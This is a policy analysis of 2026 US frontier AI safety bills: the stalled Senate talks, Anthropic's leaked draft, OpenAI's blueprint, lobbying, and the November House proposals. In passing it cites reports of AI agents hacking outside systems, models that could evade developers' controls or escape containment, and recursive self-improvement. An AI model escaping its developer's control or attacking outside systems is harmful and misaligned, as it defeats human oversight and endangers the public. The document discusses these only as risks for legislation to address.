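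The reported terms also did not specify how much of this the public would see. A Secretary who accepted one company's safeguards in a confidential letter would set a precedent that its competitors could not read. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right had already asked the administration to explain its secret testing framework, according to LaCasse, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it. A duty of care would work better if the government published its reasons for accepting or rejecting a safeguard, with dangerous technical details removed.

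### The power to block a release

The sources agreed that federal courts would have a role when the government wanted to stop a release, but the extent of the government's power was unsettled. In the version Rozen described, the government would decide and the company could challenge the decision in court. Congress could instead require the government to first ask a judge for an injunction.

The choice affects who is harmed by delay. Suppose officials object to a model just before its release, and a court needs three weeks to rule. If the government can block the model without a court order, the company loses three weeks of sales even if it wins. If the government needs an injunction, the model might be on the market for those three weeks. If the developer publishes the weights in that time, a later victory for the government would achieve little. Courts can reduce the problem by granting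 temporary orders within days, but a judge would then have to decide a very technical question on limited evidence.

Congress would also have to specify whether judges decide for themselves if a model is unsafe, perhaps after hearing rival experts, or decide only whether the official had adequate reasons. Under the second approach, the official's view would usually prevail. This choice would matter to a company at least as much as the word "reasonable."

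Even a strong blocking power might miss the danger that Coxon described. Reuters' sources spoke only of blocking releases, but LaCasse summarizes the warning as about a race to develop self-improving models, which a company can use for its own research without releasing them. The duty of care might have covered internal use, depending on whether an unreleased model counts as one of a company's "products." The FRONTIER Act's emergency provisions name internal use, so that question does not arise under them.

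### Which risks and which state laws

Cruz described the bill in a social media post as covering biological and nuclear threats, though the post may not have matched the draft. Klobuchar spoke more generally of "the greatest risks posed by AI models." Reports of AI agents hacking outside systems had helped build support for legislation, but a law limited to biological and nuclear weapons would not cover hacking or a model that escaped its developer's control. A longer list of risks would have made the duty of care much more demanding.

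The list would also have affected the states, because the bill would reportedly have blocked them from enforcing laws on "certain risks." One aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and their FRONTIER Act instead defined the limits on states by activity, such as model development or outside audits.

A federal law that overrode state rules risk by risk could divide a single state law. California requires one safety framework that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the federal law covered only weapons, the state might lose the power to enforce the part on biological weapons but keep the power to enforce the part on loss of control. Republicans who wanted one national rule would presumably have pushed for the federal law to override state rules on more subjects. It is less clear whether they would have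 accepted federal duties on all of those subjects.

States also kept legislating while the senators talked. LaCasse reports that California had just enacted S.B. 813, under which a state agency will designate IVOs to assess the risks of new frontier models, and A.B. 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The longer Congress took, the more state law a federal bill would have to displace, and the more Democrats would have to give up.

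State courts already let people sue over carelessness, and a federal duty of care could replace that protection, depending on the bill's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety still let a widower sue an engine maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices blocked most injury lawsuits over devices that federal officials had approved. If the Senate bill used the second kind of wording and let only the Commerce Secretary enforce the duty, an injured person could end up with fewer rights than before, unless the bill also explicitly preserved state injury lawsuits.

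### Cantwell's objection and her framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had commented on the legislation but was not part of the negotiations in mid-September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she posted her concerns on X on September 9 and describes senators as divided over how far the bill should go.

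Her main public demand was that scientists "at our national laboratories" test the most powerful models. In a post that Reuters quoted, she wrote that "meaningful legislation" would have them assess whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Stan identified the choice of testers as the central dispute in the talks.

Klobuchar and Cantwell both wanted government experts involved. The reported draft gave the Commerce Secretary the power to send auditors, but most of the national laboratories belong to the Energy Department. Using the laboratories would bring the bill closer to Hawley and Blumenthal's. The two departments could share the work, with the laboratories testing for weapons risks and Commerce's CAISI handling the rest, but that would add a second department, and perhaps more congressional committees, to a negotiation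 already short of time.

Under the reported terms, the Secretary could choose whether to ask for proof or send auditors, while Cantwell wanted a law that "would require" the most powerful models to undergo testing. Her version would leave less room for favoritism because every such model would be tested, but it would need enough staff to test them all.

In a Senate speech on September 15, Cantwell told colleagues to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants" and asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and real safeguards. She opposed a light-touch law and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her position left open the possibility of overriding state laws in exchange for strong federal rules. By contrast, ARI and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders the next day wanted states to be free to add their own rules whatever Congress did.

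On October 7, Cantwell published a framework for legislation and executive action, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It addressed catastrophic risks "and other AI harms," a broader scope than the biological and nuclear threats Cruz had named. Testing by the federal government was again prominent, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

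The broader scope could appeal to Democrats who worry about present harms as well as future disasters. It would also make a deal with Cruz harder, since each added harm is another subject on which Republicans may want to limit state laws. A duty of care is easier to apply to a short list of harms. A judge can ask whether a company took reasonable precautions against helping someone make a biological weapon. If the duty covered every harm from AI, the judge would have to weigh precautions against very different dangers, and a precaution against one can make another worse. Closer monitoring of users, for example, might catch a would-be attacker but intrude on everyone else's privacy.

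### Why the talks stalled

The senators had little time from the start. When Reuters first reported the terms on September 11, the House had one week of work scheduled before the November 3 election and the Senate had three. By September 16, the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut," according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

President Trump made the senators' task harder on September 14, when he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Rozen took this to suggest that Trump would not sign new rules. Speaker Johnson said companies could "self-regulate." Republican senators were therefore considering whether to vote to impose duties on a favored industry through a bill that the House might ignore and the president might veto.

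Republican leaders did not sound confident either. Thune called the bill he was working on with Klobuchar the "right approach" but wondered whether it would gain support. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to then write some of them into law. According to Roll Call, several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15.

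On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold. He said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

A second explanation had appeared by late October. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Punchbowl News had heard from unnamed sources that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power."

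This account is secondhand, and Anthropic's reported objections are ambiguous. "Ongoing" could mean that the power never expires or that orders stay in force indefinitely. Anthropic had already endorsed a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, so it may have objected to the form of this power rather than its existence. Anthropic also reportedly demanded disclosure, which suggests that the draft may have had weak public disclosure duties or none. If so, the Senate bill would have been nearly the opposite of S.B. 53, with the government judging a company's precautions and the public learning little about them.

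It is also unclear why one company's objections would stop three senators. Klobuchar may have struggled to win over other Democrats for a bill that Anthropic, a developer known for favoring regulation, did not support. But Cruz had blamed a lack of bipartisan agreement, and Trump would still have been opposed even if Anthropic had been satisfied. The dispute with Anthropic was probably only one cause of the delay.

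The three senators do not appear to have introduced their bill by early December 2026, a month before this Congress ends. In November, Senate Democrats were already debating how to set limits on AI quickly once the new Congress begins, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee would bring AI questions together, but members of committees that already oversee AI might resist it. LaCasse notes the same obstacle to a similar plan among House Democrats.

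## Anthropic's draft bill and what AI companies asked for

While the Senate talks were stalling, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. A company spokesperson confirmed it and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI safety advocates complained the loudest, because the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several places.

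The draft is 37 pages long, unfinished, and was last edited on September 29. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the findings section is empty and that the penalties, some time limits and the budget are left blank or given as figures in brackets.

### What developers would disclose

The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. That definition would cover about eighteen models instead of three, by the CSIS count from May. The main duties would fall on the biggest developers, identified by a $500 million revenue test. They would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The FRONTIER Act requires an adequacy assessment only from very large developers, so Anthropic's draft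 would apparently require outside evaluations from some developers that the FRONTIER Act exempts.

Anthropic based the draft on its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy paper from June that asked for a public risk report every six months on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the framework, readers of the report should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the company's information. Anthropic's own August report probably fell short of that standard, judging by METR's review of the unpublished version.

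In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. The table compares the draft and the Act on the disputed points.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety plans; incident reports within days | Safety frameworks; reports on new models; incident reports, usually within 72 hours |
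| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a Commerce Department license |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A federal court, for 45 days at first, if Commerce proves its case | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 days, before most court challenges |
| State laws displaced | Disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting |
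| Power to write rules | None over evaluators or model safety | Minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments |

### Evaluators without a license

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and vouch for its own qualifications. The developer could pay the evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

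Anthropic may have left out licensing because a system like the FRONTIER Act's takes time to build, and unlicensed evaluators could start years earlier. The June framework acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" and called for developers to hire evaluators within six months of a law's enactment.

Under the October draft, nobody would keep out bad evaluators. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic had described the same danger in June, calling it "evaluator shopping." It proposed that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random, and suggested exploring licenses. None of these safeguards appears in published accounts of the draft. Congress could have had both speed and quality by letting evaluators register at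 first and requiring a license after two or three years, but the draft gives Commerce no power to set standards for them at any point.

### What the government would have to prove

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to block a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds, which drew headlines such as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), are the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The two bills differ more on which dangers count, who decides, and on what evidence.

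Anthropic's draft bill covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, the harm under Anthropic's draft must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The blocking power in Anthropic's draft would apparently not apply to a model that could help someone make nerve gas, even if the danger were imminent.

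The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Hashim writes that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, since Commerce would already have to prove the danger to win, but it would give the company's lawyers a useful argument in a close case.

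Suppose that, for the developer whose biological-weapons filter failed in two days, the evaluator finishes work on March 1 and considers the risk imminent. The Commerce Department would learn of this by March 4. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model almost immediately and defend the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare its own evidence on a highly technical question, and the company could release the model on March 20 unless a judge had acted by then.

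The June order against Fable 5 shows why Anthropic might want this protection. Under the draft, the department would probably have lost in court, since weaker models could write the same exploit code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the threat of abuse seriously but would let the government block a model first and the company sue quickly afterward, since some AI disasters could not be undone. The draft also helps explain why Anthropic reportedly objected to an "ongoing injunction power" in the Senate bill. Anthropic's version offers a temporary order that only a judge can grant.

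### Which state laws would fall

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would displace the parts of California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 that deal with disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how businesses use AI.

The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act does not expressly do. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," concluded that it would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are today.

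Since Commerce could not strengthen the rules and states could not add their own, only Congress could respond if the law proved too weak. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time." Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it saw a role for agency rulemaking and wanted a federal regime to displace state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's own strongest proposals.

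### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on social media in October. He said the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to give states a clearer role on standards for independent evaluators and on a developer's ability to shut down a model. The evaluator change could save California's new law on verifiers, S.B. 813, and the shutdown change could protect a state kill-switch law, which Governor Newsom had ordered officials to study.

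Cimino promised less on blocking models. He compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards and said the standard of proof should be meaningful but not so high that the government could never meet it. Mowshowitz pointed out that under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic wants the same for AI, it could add a sentence to the bill allowing such orders.

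Cimino also said the court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other official suspending a model. How this conflict is resolved determines whether the Commerce Department could repeat the Fable order. Cimino noted that the harm thresholds came from California law but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

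On December 7, Dario Amodei gave a different account of the draft, saying that congressional offices had asked for it, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its assignment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want, but it does not fit well with the spokesperson's endorsement in October. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text.

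### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had proposed its own federal law on June 2 in a paper titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It called its approach "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress would turn the common features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules and then displace state laws on the same risks. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year.

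The blueprint's main addition was compulsory testing. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

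The tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also have no pass mark, but they would be classified, so the public would learn more from OpenAI's version. It would also protect companies better from delay.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's main concern was that Congress could displace state laws in a day, while the evaluation methods, certified assessors and definitions that the federal system needs might take years. The blueprint never defines "severe risk," although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

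Khan also criticized the deadline, since the test would lapse when CAISI was too busy to finish it in time. A limited extension would be safer than automatic permission. Khan doubted the need to build a private auditing industry from nothing for only about five frontier developers, because government assessors might be faster to set up and more independent. The same question applies to Anthropic's evaluators and to the FRONTIER Act's IVOs.

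On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under the proposal, developers would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Because this would be an agreement among developers, Congress would still have to decide whether to make breaking a limit illegal.

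### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The other large companies have said less in public about particular bills, though their general principles are clearer. In comments to the White House in March 2025, Google asked for a national approach to frontier AI in place of differing state rules. Google and Meta both belong to NetChoice, the trade group that objected to the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, but its members may not all share that position.

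In 2023 Microsoft asked for much stricter regulation than any of these companies supports now. Its paper *Governing AI* proposed that the government license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. In 2025 Microsoft and Google signed the European Union's code of practice, which includes safety commitments for the largest models. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI law.

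### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. Meta's figure covers every subject the company lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI bills.

Campaign money is easier to connect to AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other donors launched the political group Leading the Future in August 2025. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not evidence of OpenAI's position. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

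On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helped found Public First. The donation is relevant to weighing Carson's views, though he has kept arguing for rules stricter than those in Anthropic's draft.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in November 2025. Bores was still defending a safety standard at the time, because amendments did not remove the bill's release ban until a month later.

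### Why companies support disclosure laws

Several large developers have accepted disclosure laws while resisting rules on how safe a model must be. They may hope a mild law will prevent a strict one. Like many outside experts, they may also be unsure what a good strict rule would require.

Disclosure places a light burden on companies, which fits the first explanation. When Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53, it wrote that the law's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. OpenAI's blueprint would then have made laws of this kind the basis for displacing state rules. But a company that sincerely believed disclosure worked would also recommend what it was already doing, so the light burden alone cannot show which explanation is right.

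There is better evidence for real uncertainty. In a 2024 letter on S.B. 1047, quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, Anthropic argued against prescribing preventive measures while the field was "still iterating to determine best practices," and suggested holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. That would have suited a company that wanted to avoid supervision, but researchers who don't sell models, such as Cotra, also think the science is immature. Anthropic changed its position as models improved. Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 it wanted governments to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation." Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and a company in that position might be expected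 to avoid inviting new legal duties.

A company that is unsure about standards should want an agency that can tighten the rules as knowledge improves, while one trying to head off stricter rules should want fixed duties and no competing state laws. In 2025 Anthropic said that regulators should be able to update their rules. Uncertainty about the science does not explain why its October draft would have given Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or models and would have preempted states that might otherwise have set them.

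OpenAI's blueprint would delay compulsory tests until CAISI is ready, which makes sense if nobody yet knows how to run them well. But it would deny CAISI the power to block a release even after CAISI had become expert. Khan considers it legitimate to avoid placing a single government censor between a company and its customers, but warns that this leaves no way to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has a more direct reason for the same caution, because officials had already shut down its best models once. Mowshowitz concludes that the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. That would explain the demanding court procedure, but a company worried about arbitrary officials could still have supported licensed evaluators and published standards, which would leave officials with less discretion.

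## The November 2026 House proposals: federal minimums and corrective orders

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a federal law that would replace state rules on frontier safety, but two House proposals from November 19, 2026 would set federal duties that states could add to. Lori Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act. Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) outlined a separate bill. Democrats had won the midterm elections sixteen days earlier, and the current Congress had only weeks left, so both proposals matter mainly for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

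### What the midterms changed

Democrats will take over the Senate, where Republicans now hold 53 of the 100 seats. A letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026), which mentions wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, says Democrats could have as many as 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Republicans in the current Congress need seven Democrats.

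Republicans won 220 of the 435 House seats in 2024, and a swing big enough for Democrats to win Kansas and Mississippi would almost certainly have ended that majority. The size of the majority matters less in the House than in the Senate, because a united House majority can pass a bill without votes from the other party.

Control of the committees may matter as much as the extra votes. Maria Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce in place of Ted Cruz, who twice postponed a markup of AI legislation in 2026. She wants mandatory testing by the national laboratories. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California is the senior Democrat on Science, Space, and Technology. The party's members vote on who becomes chair, but they usually choose the most senior member.

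A Democratic chair won't necessarily favor safety standards. Lofgren asked Governor Newsom to veto California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, partly because she thought the methods for testing AI safety were too immature to write into law.

Democrats also have many competing plans. Cantwell published her framework on October 7, the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Ted Lieu has his kill-switch bill and has promised a broader Democratic framework by the end of the year. A new majority can usually get only a few of its bills through the Senate, so the party will have to choose among these plans or combine them.

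### The dispute over a select committee

John Hickenlooper, a newly reelected Colorado Democrat, wants the Senate to consider creating a committee on AI. He suggested this in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader, and asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation."

Hickenlooper's plan includes support for outside evaluators and clear rules for holding companies accountable, both of which would fit the FRONTIER Act. But he also wants the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. None of the main House bills goes that far. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that he would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, which the government licenses or certifies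 before anyone may use them.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan AI committee in September, before Hickenlooper proposed one (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted its work to cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy use, according to his office. On an agenda that long, catastrophic risk would compete for attention with subjects that affect voters every day.

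The dispute is partly about jurisdiction. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can write and approve bills, but the House's select committee on competition with China can only investigate and make recommendations. An AI committee that could write bills would take work from Commerce just as Cantwell was due to become its chair. One that could only investigate would threaten her less, but any bill would still have to go through the existing committees. Hickenlooper wrote that the new body could "complement" them, but did not specify whether it could write legislation.

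A select committee could also slow the regulation its supporters want. The Senate would have to pass a resolution to create it, which Republicans could delay, and the committee would then need members and staff. The Commerce Committee already has both, along with a bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had nearly finished.

### Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan's revisions address several of the main complaints about the July version. The table shows what each change would replace and whether it would move the bill toward safety standards.

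| July version | November revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| States lose the power to regulate three subjects | Stricter state rules survive | Leaves room for state standards |
| A developer may refuse its verifier's recommendations | The government can order it to fix specific failures | Toward standards |
| Each very large developer picks its own verifier | The government assigns evaluators and guarantees their access | Stronger outside assessment |
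| Failed safeguards that nobody exploits are not incidents | Developers report near misses | More disclosure |
| One Under Secretary, with no money authorized | A new Office of AI Security | Capacity to enforce either kind of rule |

#### A floor for state law

Under the revision, California, New York and Illinois could keep any rule on disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting that is stricter than the federal one.

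The difference would be large for some mid-sized developers. One example would be a company that has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines that spending to include security and evaluation as well as training. California requires this company to publish and follow a safety framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The July bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. On the sponsors' reading, the bill would also end California's requirement, leaving the company with fewer safety duties than before. If the federal law were a floor, the company would keep its California duties.

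A federal minimum would also address the objection that the July bill limits the states years before licensed verifiers are ready. If state laws stayed in force, a delay in the federal program would leave the public no worse off than it is now.

The floor would remove the doubt that the July bill leaves about whether states may set their own safety standards, but it would not create a federal one. California published recommendations for state-set baseline standards on November 18, the day before Trahan released her revisions, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If California adopted such standards, developers would probably apply them nationwide, because few companies would train a separate model for one state.

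#### Orders to fix specific failures

The power to issue corrective orders moves the bill furthest toward standards, because it gives the government an option between a verifier's advice and an emergency order. In the earlier example, a verifier reported on March 1 that a biological-weapons filter was inadequate, and the company still planned to release the model on March 20. Under this revision, the government could order the company to strengthen the filter by a certain date. An official, rather than the company, would then make the final decision on whether the filter was good enough.

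If the order gave the company 60 days from March 1, the company could release the model on schedule and sell it for six weeks before the repair was due. The order would protect people during those weeks only if the government could also restrict the model, or at least the risky part of it.

The reach of the power to issue corrective orders also depends on what counts as a failure. If a developer fails only when it departs from its own framework, a corrective order would work much like the court injunctions that the July bill already allows, though perhaps faster, and a company with a vague framework would face little risk of an order. If a weak safeguard counts as a failure even when the company followed its framework, the government would in effect set safety standards one case at a time. If the first order about a filter were public, other developers would treat it as a guide to what the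 government expects.

Orders would have to be specific for courts to uphold them. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable," because the order did not say which practices had to change. An order to make the filter "adequate" would have the same defect. An order that the filter withstand two weeks of attack by qualified experts would be specific enough, but officials would need a technical reason for choosing two weeks. They could gather such reasons gradually if they issued orders case by case, whereas they would need them at the start to set a general standard.

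#### Assigned evaluators with guaranteed access

The July bill already gives verifiers broad access, but it lets each very large developer choose its own. If the government assigned verifiers instead, much of the pressure on them to be lenient would disappear, because developers could no longer hire the least demanding ones. Anthropic's June framework and ARI's blueprint had raised versions of this idea.

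Having the agency assign evaluators weakens one argument for private verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation expected developers to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, but developers cannot do that if they cannot switch, so the agency would have to drop poor evaluators itself. The agency could also misuse its power to choose by sending a hostile evaluator to a company the president disliked. Random selection from a qualified pool would make that harder. But if only one organization could assess a biological-weapons filter, neither random selection nor the developer's choice would make much difference.

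Guaranteed access is most useful when an evaluator reaches a conclusion the company dislikes. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, and a company can decline to invite a critic back. A legal right to return would let an evaluator check whether a fix had worked. The evaluator could still only assess the company, and requiring changes would take a government order.

#### Near misses and the new office

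The July bill already covers some near misses, but it does not cover a safeguard that fails without anyone exploiting the failure. A duty to report near misses would require more disclosure but would not by itself require any company to be safer.

Deciding which close calls matter is hard. The June draft covered any failure of a safeguard, which was too broad. A threshold based on what the model could have done would produce fewer trivial reports. For example, a developer might report a bypass that exposed dangerous weapons knowledge but not one that produced a rude joke.

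In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to prescribe how developers contain their models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). A containment rule would specify the barriers needed to prevent a model from escaping, going further than near-miss reports that inform officials after an escape. Subramanyam also pushed for a markup in September, but the House does not appear to have held one.

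The Office of AI Security is a response to the complaint that the July bill barely created the agency meant to carry it out. The July bill gives its Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

Even if the law created the office, Congress would have to fund it every year. The office would also compete with AI companies and the Commerce Department's existing testing center for the same small group of experts. The corrective orders depend on those experts because determining why a filter failed and how to fix it takes specialist knowledge that a lawyer wouldn't need to spot a missed reporting deadline.

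### The SAFE AI Act outline

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's proposed Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, says this would happen under "strong government oversight and due process." Outsiders would check the companies' work. Violations could bring civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger."

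The sponsors present the SAFE AI Act as a safety law. Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise," and the announcement refers to federal safety requirements. But a framework is still a company's promise unless an official can reject a weak one. If the final bill lets the government set minimum contents for frameworks and order changes, it will be a safety-standards law. If the government can only check that a framework exists and that the company followed it, the bill will be similar to California's S.B. 53, but with federal inspectors.

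Maloy's statement is similarly unclear about what developers would have to do before release. She said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That could mean a developer only has to publish its test results on the day of release, or that it can't release the system until someone accepts them. Requiring that acceptance would be pre-release approval, which Republicans have been much less willing to support.

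The emergency authority will need a clear trigger. Bureau of AI, a trade site for risk managers, objected to the federal and California proposals because they depend on officials recognizing an approaching catastrophe and on the shutdown procedure working. If "immediate danger" meant that the harm itself must be close, the term would avoid the ambiguity in the FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent risk.

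The outline goes well beyond the transparency bill that Beyer helped introduce in 2023. He said recent AI incidents and warnings from experts made the new proposal urgent, and that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees of jurisdiction.

Maloy's support may be the most politically important part of the outline. She is a Republican who favors federal duties and says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to add safeguards. Her position is evidence against the claim that Republicans will accept rules for AI companies only in return for limits on the states, though so far this evidence comes from only one member.

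### What Republicans would lose

The FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, do not appear to have endorsed Trahan's revisions. In their July summary, they promised uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin also praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies. A federal floor would let states keep setting different rules, including for developers that Congress had chosen not to regulate.

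A federal minimum would add to companies' duties without removing any state ones. If someone stole a model's weights and used them to hurt people, the developer might have to report to the federal government and New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under three different definitions of an incident. This reporting would be a minor burden for a company with billions in revenue. New state safety standards could cost far more, particularly if one state required a safeguard that another considered unnecessary or harmful.

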